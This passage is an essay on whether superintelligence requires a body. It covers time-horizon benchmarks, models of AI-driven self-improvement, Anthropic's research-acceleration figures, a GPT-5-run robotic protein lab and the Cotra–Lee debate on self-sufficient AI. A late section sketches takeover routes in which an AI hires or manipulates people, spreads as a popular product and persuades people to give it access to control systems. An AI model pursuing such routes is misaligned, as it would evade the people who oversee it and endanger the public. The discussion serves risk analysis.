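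### What long tasks show about relevance

If machines could not tell what is relevant, they should do especially badly at long tasks. Someone repairing a large program has to decide which of several thousand files to open, which warnings to ignore and when to give up on an idea. An agent that made these decisions the way Dennett's robots did would almost never finish.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then has the models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so GPT-5's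 may be closer to three hours. By May 2026 METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

A simple model shows how large this change is. If a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work, and its horizon is *h* minutes, it will complete a task of *t* minutes with probability 2^(−*t*/*h*). GPT-4's chance of making a fatal mistake would then be about 18 per cent per minute, GPT-5's about 0.3 per cent and Mythos Preview's at most 0.07 per cent. LeCun used much the same arithmetic to argue that errors doom language models, but the error rate has fallen by a factor of more than 200 in three years.

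None of these models has a living body, yet they must be identifying what is relevant well enough to do many hours of skilled work, whatever we call that process. This is strong evidence against the claim that only living things can identify what is relevant, at least for computer-based work.

METR (May 2026), however, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the figures don't show whether the trend continues to tasks that take weeks. The figures also reflect a success rate of only 50%. And because METR's tasks come with instructions and a way to score the result, Jaeger and colleagues could argue that people had already turned a large world into a small one.

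ARC-AGI-3 addresses part of this reply, since players have to discover the goal of each unfamiliar game, and the best systems now do well on the test. But a designer still decided what the games contain and what counts as winning. Neither test shows whether a machine could run a laboratory for a year, decide which disease to study, and notice that a contaminated sample is more interesting than the planned experiment.

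### What would support the living-body view

The view that only a living body can supply goals and relevance would gain support if machines kept improving at tasks that people had defined for them but stopped improving at tasks where they had to decide what the problem was. The evidence would be stronger if they failed in ways the view predicts, such as overlooking something important that nobody had told them to look for. Experiments would also have to rule out other explanations, such as poor memory or a shortage of suitable training, by reducing these problems and showing that the failures remained.

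Researchers could also compare two robots with the same sensors, software and amount of training. One would have to find its own power and repair its own damage. Technicians would power and repair the other, which would receive equally informative rewards. If the first coped much better with unfamiliar situations, that would suggest that having something at stake matters. But even this result would favour Man and Damasio more than Jaeger and colleagues, because somebody would have built the successful robot.

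Bishop predicts that a human working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone, because he thinks computers lack understanding, consciousness and creative insight. This is easier to check, since researchers can give the same problems to an AI alone and to the same AI working with an expert. If experts stop improving the results in one field after another, his prediction is wrong. If experts keep helping by choosing which questions to ask, that would be some evidence that the AI lacks an ability to judge relevance, but not that only a living body could supply it.

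Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, and counts a property as a requirement only if a system without it could not do this in some substantial class of domains. To meet this standard, defenders of the living-body view would have to name tasks that no machine without a life to preserve could learn. Jaeger and colleagues point to open-ended problems in general, but that claim is too vague to test until someone picks particular problems.

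Other parts of the view can't be tested by measuring performance. *The Embodied Hijack* describes a tradition in which agency depends on how a system's capacities are organised and sustained as well as on what it does. Engineers could inspect a machine to see whether it makes and repairs its own parts, but no score could show whether its goals are really its own, whether anything matters to it or whether it feels anything. These questions may be very important for deciding how to treat the machine, but they don't affect whether it is superintelligent, which depends only on what it can do.

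## Whether AI can improve itself inside data centres

The strongest reason to think that superintelligence needs no body is that AI research is done on computers. AI researchers test ideas with training runs, which happen entirely inside a computer, whereas a chemist has to wait for a reaction in a flask. If AI systems learn to do this research well, they could improve their successors without waiting for anyone to build a capable robot hand, and Good's intelligence explosion could take place in existing data centres.

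### One turn of the loop

Suppose an AI system working as a researcher suspects that models waste training time on web pages that are nearly identical. It might proceed like this:

1. It proposes removing the near-copies from the training data.
2. It writes a program that finds them, and fixes the bugs that turn up on a small sample.
3. It trains two small models, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.
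4. It compares how well the two models predict text that neither has seen, then repeats the test with larger models to see whether the gain lasts.
5. If the gain lasts, the developers use the filter when they train their next large model, which can then take over as the researcher.

Each step passes only information to the next. The physical requirements come mainly from the training runs, which need chips, electricity, cooling and a building. A run on 10,000 chips that each draw one kilowatt uses 7.2 million kilowatt-hours in a month. If the researcher is an AI, having ideas and writing code also take up chips, because its thinking is computation.

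The loop therefore depends on people to make the chips and replace the ones that fail, although no step requires the AI doing the research to have a body. AI can't get better hardware until a factory builds it, so the claim that it could improve itself without a body applies only to software.

The loop also needs scores, and code and proofs are easier to score than advice about mixing concrete. The loop may well make models much better at AI research and mathematics before it makes them much better at anything useful to a builder.

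### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, denied that any such loop would lead to an explosion. He later designed the first of the ARC-AGI tests. His essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) argues roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is always adapted to a particular body and environment, so there is no such thing as a general ability to solve problems.
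2. A mind's circumstances limit what it can achieve. Most people with exceptionally high IQs do not achieve exceptional things.
3. Most human ability is stored outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions.
4. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own. Civilisation improves its own abilities, but gradually and through the work of billions of people.
5. Therefore, an AI that improved only its own "brain" would soon find that its surroundings were holding it back.

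To illustrate the first step, Chollet imagined a newly made human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, and doubted that it would survive more than a few days. He is probably right about the brain, but an AI system doing research in a data centre is much better prepared for its surroundings. Developers train it on code and the results of running code, then have it write and run code, so if intelligence has to fit its surroundings, this system's intelligence fits unusually well.

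Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, answered Chollet the same year in *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. He pointed out that human brains evolved without facing any problems that involved rockets, yet people reached the Moon. An ability that develops in one environment can work in many others. Chollet could reply, as in his third point, that people got there with the help of several centuries of physics. That's true, but language models start with that physics because their training text includes it.

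The fourth step compares the wrong things, because nobody expects one AI system to do all the research alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* These agents can share code, notes and results. Though far from a civilisation, such a group is also very different from a single isolated brain.

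Chollet's best point has little to do with bodies. He observed that science already improves itself, since better science produces better instruments and better-trained scientists, yet it seems to advance at a fairly steady rate while the effort put into it grows exponentially. If AI research behaves the same way, which is a quantitative question, automating it will not produce an intelligence explosion.

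### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out a simple model of this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It concerns software efficiency, or how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers.

Let *A* be software efficiency and *E* the total research effort so far. Each doubling of *E* yields *r* doublings of *A*, so *A* is proportional to *Eʳ*. Assume that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*) for each doubling of *A*, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

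Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 2, the second takes 1.41 times as much work, but twice as many researchers finish it in 8.5 months. The third takes six months and the fifth takes three. If *r* is 0.5, the second doubling takes four times as much work, so it takes two years even with twice as many researchers. The third takes four years and the fifth takes sixteen.

Much smaller differences in *r* also matter a good deal, as the table shows. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

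| *r* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 2 years | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 8 months | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 3 months | 3.3 years |

Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below. When it slows, efficiency still keeps growing, though ever more slowly, rather than settling at a fixed level as Heylighen predicted for closed systems. If *r* stayed at 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 41 months. No real process can do that because every task takes some minimum amount of computing. *r* must therefore eventually fall, and the interesting question is how many doublings happen before it does.

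Eth and Davidson thought it quite plausible that *r* is currently above 1, but the estimates come from a few fields of software and vary widely. Thorstad gives a reason to expect a low value. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't solve this problem, he argues, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who does the research.

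His main example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so the industry kept up this pace only by increasing its research effort eighteen-fold. But the example supports him less than it seems to. Those 43 years contain about 21 doublings of transistors, and an eighteen-fold increase in effort is about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, so *r* was still about 5 even though ideas had become much harder to find. Software may be quite different, but evidence that ideas are getting harder to find does not by itself show that progress will fade.

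Thorstad's other argument is a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion. He cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. If software efficiency works the same way, a thousandfold increase might let a data centre run a thousand times as many AI researchers without making any of them much cleverer.

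### More thinking or more experiments

The model includes only researchers as an input to research, but researchers also need chips to run experiments, so progress still depends on the physical world. If ten thousand researchers join a thousand who share one cluster of chips, the group may have about ten times as many good ideas but hardly any more results.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power ("compute"), which is roughly how easily one can replace the other. In a common formula, the pace of progress is (½*Lᵖ* + ½*Cᵖ*)^(1/*p*), where *L* is research labour, *C* is compute and the elasticity is 1/(1 − *p*). If the elasticity is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *C*. The next table starts from a pace of 1 and increases labour while compute stays the same.

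| Elasticity | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could at most double the pace of progress, so an intelligence explosion could not happen until there were more chips. With an elasticity of 2, it could happen without them.

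Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how the mix of researchers and compute changed as the cost of compute changed relative to salaries. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, the elasticity was well above 1. It fell to about zero when they instead counted how many experiments a company could afford at the scale of its largest AI models, which have grown enormously. The same data therefore support an intelligence explosion or rule it out, depending on whether useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the models they are meant to improve.

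Davidson had already answered the objection in April 2025. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and that cleverer researchers would choose better experiments, make fewer coding mistakes and stop hopeless runs early. He also pointed out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. And he doubted that estimates from ordinary industries, where the ratio of workers to machines changes only modestly, apply to a case where labour increases by a factor of thousands.

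Even where compute limits the pace, the limit may be high. By the formula above, an elasticity of 0.83 allows the pace to rise up to 32-fold. However, Davidson's first point is weakest for ideas that work in small models but fail in large ones, because only a large run can show which ideas those are.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes something in between, with the pace of progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. This sets no upper limit on the pace, but a tenfold increase on fixed compute would take 66 times the labour. The feedback is also harder to sustain, because when software efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles but the pace of research rises by a factor of only 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Progress then accelerates only if *r* is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling would take 22 per cent longer than the last,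 whereas it would take less time if the pace rose in proportion to labour. If Davidson is right that better algorithms also allow more experiments on the same compute, the threshold moves back towards 1.

### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, and many of them are self-reported. In September 2026 the company said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Mint explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic's own models rated the work, using records such as Slack messages.

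Any projection of this trend depends heavily on the curve used. If Claude's share was 1 per cent in February, a straight line would take it to 51 per cent by February 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points would take it to 92 per cent. A larger share also need not mean faster progress, since AI may take over the least important work first.

Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published on 16 October, gives some idea of what slows the loop down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents worked more total hours than its staff for the first time in March 2026. The agents that employees direct spent around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. The agents' hours measure how long they ran, not whether they did anything useful, as iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников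 с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out. In some teams, reading all the output from the interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. Code review has also become a bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

These delays all occur because the agents wait for people to read, judge and decide. People do this work at a keyboard, so the agents' lack of a body does not cause the delays. If AI systems are not yet ready to take over these decisions, it is because their judgement is not good enough, and a robot body would not obviously improve it.

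### Whether the pace has doubled

Claude's share of the work is weak evidence of how quickly the models improve, so researchers have also tried to measure that speed. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling either. The same month, Tom Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

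METR reported higher figures two months later, after its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Anthropic's choices partly shaped METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the company had the right to redact it and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

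The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimates that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI. It found no sign that limits on algorithms, data or compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

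*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists some reasons for caution. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are the tasks a loop inside a data centre should improve first. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR also found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

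Things other than AI can also speed up AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Staff surveys give far higher numbers but are poor evidence. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Under Greenblatt's formula, 12 times the labour on fixed compute would make progress about 3.9 times as fast, roughly double what METR measured. METR gave little weight to an earlier Anthropic survey it reviewed in May, partly because the sample was small and because of how the company had framed the questions.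 In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guessed that AI had made the labour about 1.55 times as fast, not the claimed 4 times. Thomas Kwa argued in a July note for METR that individual researchers' gains were plausibly more than twofold, since they were merging eight times as much code per day.

### Credit for the chips

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. But the self-improvement loop also needs chips for experiments, not just for training the final model. Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's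 share to less than half.

Under the formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the gain. A system limited to the chips it already had would therefore have accelerated less than Anthropic did. One could reasonably argue that AI also caused Anthropic's chip purchases, because the extra chips were worth buying only once AI had supplied more ideas to test on them. But that doesn't apply to a system that can't get more chips.

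The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which shortages of energy and chips slow AI progress. Anthropic thinks this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. But that progress came in years when the industry was building data centres as fast as it could, so it can't show what AI would do in a data centre that stopped growing. To find out, a company would have to freeze the compute it uses for research, leave its AI systems to improve the software, and see whether each gain came sooner than the last, which it has little reason to do while racing its competitors.

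## Acting and experimenting through instruments, networks and human hands

An AI system can test an idea about software almost entirely inside a data centre, since the experiments are training runs. But to test an idea about ageing or nuclear fusion, someone or something has to mix chemicals, grow cells or build a reactor, and then wait for the results.

### Kelly's criticism of "thinkism"

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone. In his 2008 Technium essay *Thinkism*, he argued against a scenario in which an AI becomes smarter than humans and transforms the world within days. In the version he quotes, the AI takes a few hours to work out how artificial proteins fold and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later it receives the parts of a tiny machine that can build more advanced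 machines.

Kelly imagined such an AI appearing on 12 February 2045, and predicted that not much would happen the next day. He argued that nobody can discover how cells age just by reading existing research and thinking about it, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Someone has to do the experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years, however clever the experimenter is. A computer could simulate a cell faster than real time, but researchers would still have to check the simulation against real cells, which can't be sped up. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

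Kelly concluded that a useful AI has to be "embodied in the world". This is a much weaker requirement than the one Brooks or Heylighen had in mind. Physicists learn about particles they can't see or touch, such as the Higgs boson, by reading collider data on a screen, and an AI can read the same data. So Kelly's argument shows that a superintelligence would need access to experiments, but not that it would need limbs.

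Kelly also accepted that people could probably build a machine smarter than themselves, and in 2008 he argued only that its achievements would come slowly. He was more sceptical later, in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, where he repeated the argument about experiments but also called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions.

Protein folding, which was part of the scenario Kelly attacked, tests his view. The AI program AlphaFold now predicts protein shapes so well that its creators won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It saves biologists a great deal of laboratory work, so computation can sometimes replace experiments that once seemed unavoidable. But AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, which is roughly what Kelly would have expected.

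### What limits the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects far more from AI than Kelly does but accepts much of this argument. He imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. The AI has no body, but it can do anything a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials, directing people and operating robots or laboratory equipment.

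Amodei doubts both that these geniuses would transform the world in days and that they would add very little. In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is how much an extra unit of it helps when the other inputs stay the same. More pilots, for example, are not much use to an air force that has run out of planes. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence and lists five things that could limit its returns. The table gives his list with an example of each, but the judgements in the last column are not his.

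| Limit | Example | Would a robot body help? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed pace | No, though more robots could run more experiments at once |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have too few results to choose between theories | Only by helping to build a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Small errors ruin long-range forecasts of chaotic systems | No |
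| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have to follow the law | No |
| Physical laws | A chip can hold only so many transistors | No |

Human scientists face these limits too. A chemist waits just as long for a reaction to finish as an AI without a body. These limits are good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would transform the world overnight, but they don't count against a disembodied system in particular. Robots could mainly add capacity, because a laboratory with more of them can run more experiments at once.

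Amodei expects many of the limits to loosen over time. For example, an AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers now have to learn from live animals. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei still concedes too much, and doesn't see how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks. That doubt is fair, but a general hope of finding a way around them is not a reason to expect any particular experiment to take less time.

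### A ten-year project

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to experiments too. Suppose a research project takes ten years, half of them spent waiting for physical results. If an AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 years. If it thinks a hundred times as fast, the project takes five years and about 18 days, and no further increase in thinking speed can bring the total below five years.

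This assumes that a cleverer researcher would do the same experiments in the same order. Suppose the five years of waiting consist of 20 three-month experiments, done one after another. A researcher who chose experiments better might need only eight, which would take two years. Or if the 20 experiments fell into five groups of four, and those within a group didn't depend on one another's results, a laboratory that could run four at a time would finish in 15 months.

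The minimum time is therefore set by the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the one before. Intelligence can shorten some of these chains but not others. Researchers have to wait five years to observe directly whether a drug prevents heart attacks over that period.

Amodei thinks biological research could go much faster. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. One of his examples is the gene-editing technique CRISPR. Biologists had known about the natural version, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

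This example may benefit from hindsight. Biologists in 1990 knew about many odd features of bacteria and had no sign that this one would matter. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, and he describes his predictions as guesses. Still, if the natural mechanism was available for 25 years, at least some of the delay came from a shortage of ideas, and an AI without a body could supply ideas.

### How a closed-loop laboratory works

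An AI can already run some physical experiments through automated equipment. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston and gave it the task of making a protein more cheaply. The method was cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the protein-making machinery from broken-up cells instead of keeping the cells alive. It requires a mixture of many ingredients that affect one another, so it is hard to predict which recipe will work best. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe the loop, which works roughly like this:

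1. GPT-5 designs a batch of recipes for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells.
2. A checking program rejects any design that the laboratory couldn't carry out, such as one that uses an unavailable ingredient or too much liquid.
3. Other software turns the design into instructions for the machines. Robotic arms and a track move the plate between instruments, which dispense the ingredients.
4. The plate stays warm in an incubator, usually for 20 hours. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can work out from the brightness how much of it each well has produced.
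5. The results go back to GPT-5, which analyses them, writes notes on what it thinks happened, and designs the next batch.

Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best earlier recipe, a saving of 40 per cent. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates in the main experiment had serious design flaws. In one, a unit conversion error left the wells with nothing but two sugars.

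Automation shortened the project by running many reactions at once, though it could not make the reaction itself any faster. The 36,000 incubations of 20 hours each would have taken about 82 years one after another, but the laboratory finished them in six months. The six rounds of incubation required only five days of unavoidable waiting, under 3 per cent of the total. With more machines and fewer interruptions, the project could have gone many times faster before the speed of the chemistry became the limit. Automation could not speed up a study that had to follow mice through their whole lives nearly as much, because most of the time would be unavoidable waiting.

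### What people still did

Smith and colleagues say that people mostly prepared the materials, loaded them into the machines and unloaded them, but their account shows that people also did some work that took more skill. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions the machines followed to carry out the procedure, and GPT-5 only filled in the recipes. The staff also grew the bacteria and extracted the cell machinery.

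In the first round, wells with the same recipe often gave very different results, and GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. Staff tested the liquids by hand and changed several, partly to stop solids from forming. This greatly reduced the variation. The record price also depended on manual work. It came from reactions that the team ran by hand in small tubes, which let in more oxygen than the plates do.

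It is also hard to tell how much GPT-5 contributed to the saving. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave GPT-5 access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract. To separate these effects, researchers would have to change one thing at a time and compare GPT-5 with an ordinary optimisation program using the same robots.

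OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one production system, and that laboratory work still needs experienced operators to handle practical details. When the team tried one of the new recipes on twelve other proteins, only six showed up clearly on a standard test. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant, which seems about right.

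One could call the laboratory GPT-5's body, since it had sensors and machinery that acted on the world. But GPT-5 received its results in batches, often a day or more after it had acted, whereas a person carrying a tray across a crowded room senses and adjusts continuously. Either the laboratory counts as a body, and engineers have already built one, or a system without a body can discover new facts about the physical world, provided that people keep the equipment running.

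### Borrowing human hands

Most laboratories have no such robots, but an AI could tell the people who work there what to do. Amodei compares this to a senior scientist who directs graduate students and may rarely touch the equipment. How well this works depends partly on how much skill an AI can convey in words.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks without human guidance. Half could use ordinary internet resources such as search engines and videos, and the other half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

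Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. People with AI help did slightly better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the steps of each. The researchers estimated from all the tasks combined that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times, which includes both a modest handicap and a substantial benefit.

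The trial can't show that AI was useless, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, which left only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But it does suggest that the models help beginners in the lab less than their excellent scores on written biology tests implied.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn practical laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text, which fits the evidence that text records little of what hands do. Participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the only task for which the researchers checked this. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI help became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced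 that it would have helped.

The trial tested beginners who asked an AI for advice, not an AI that directs people. The participants decided what to ask, and may not have known enough to ask the right question or recognise a bad answer. About 40 per cent of those with AI help never showed the models a picture of their work. An AI in charge of a project could require its workers to wear cameras, watch what they did and interrupt them when they made a mistake. It could also hire experienced technicians, who already have the necessary manual skills, so it would only have to tell them what it wanted.

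The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and much better ones have appeared since. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. The same model helped to set a record at Ginkgo, where robots did the repetitive work and experienced staff did the rest. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but the contrast suggests that an AI's knowledge is much more useful when skilled people or reliable robots carry out the work. If so, an AI that relied on people would need skilled workers, who are harder to find than willing ones.

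### Whether an AI without a body can do harm

An AI could hurt people without having a body. Yampolskiy lists the opposite view among the common objections to worrying about AI, and replies that it ignores how connected the modern world is. An AI with internet access could hire people, pay them in digital currency, and interfere with the many devices and services that computers control. Human fraudsters can already empty someone's bank account by telephone without meeting the victim.

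*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a critic who claims that "nothing on the end of a USB cable" could use the nasty tricks people use to escape slavery, and responds that this underestimates an AI that is good at manipulating people. The cable limits what the machine can do, but only as long as everyone at the other end refuses to help it.

Yampolskiy's reply is right about the body, but he makes affecting the world sound easier than it may be. Each of his routes depends on someone's cooperation or on a weakness in someone's security. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats access as a separate requirement, alongside capability and autonomy. The same model may be fairly harmless in an isolated test and dangerous when it can use tools or contribute to important decisions. Even a system that can only produce text has some influence if people follow its advice.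 Developers can reduce the danger by restricting access, but only if they can enforce the restrictions and the system has no other route to the outside world. In 2026, AI agents did reach the computer systems of real organisations without authorisation.

Doing harm is also much easier than taking control. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014), Brian Tomasik discusses J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to become a world power would have to outpace the whole world economy, with its billions of people, natural resources and machinery. Hall thinks the AI would do better to specialise and sell its services like everyone else. Tomasik finds this fairly convincing, but he points out that becoming a popular product would be a good way for an AI to spread, and that it might then persuade people to give it access to important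 control systems. He considers this route, which doesn't require a robot at any stage, more plausible than a takeover by a rapidly self-improving AI.

An AI that took this route would still depend on people to keep its chips and power supply working. If it harmed them badly enough, it would endanger its own existence unless it had machines to replace them.

The same dependence shows up on a small scale in the laboratory. People have to build and repair the instruments, clean up spills, notice when a liquid looks wrong and make the materials. GPT-5 suggested several enzymes as possible ways to make the protein more cheaply, but the team left most of them out because it couldn't buy them.

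## How long the lack of robots could delay superintelligence

The staff who loaded plates and mended instruments at Ginkgo are a tiny fraction of the people AI depends on. Others mine quartz, make chips, run power stations and drive delivery lorries. Machines could take over all this work only if robots were much better and far more numerous, so the delay depends on how quickly engineers can improve robots and how quickly factories can build them.

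### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. AI systems would be self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power stations and buildings just to stay switched on. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

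Cotra thinks this is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. The AI systems would need to be running the mines and power stations already, or at least have enough robots in place to take over. She doubts that this requirement would cause a delay of more than a couple of years once the systems were able to do the work, because AI companies automate their own work as fast as they can.

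The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, expects a much longer wait. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never happen.

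Lee's main reason is his experience with delivery robots. Six years earlier he had visited a university where Starship's robots, simple boxes on wheels, delivered lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects they needed too much maintenance and earned too little, and he doesn't think any major breakthrough was missing. This is good evidence that a working robot can spread slowly. But delivering lunch is not very profitable, and investors would have a much stronger reason to solve the problems of a robot that could do most manual work.

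Cotra and Lee also disagree about why today's humanoids are not more useful. Cotra suspects the main problem is the AI controlling them, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing bodies useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, particularly the hands. He says some of his ideas probably come from Brooks's essay on touch, so his doubts about hands add little independent support to Brooks's.

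Lee also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when it gets cut. He thinks matching the body might take a completely different technology from steel and plastic.

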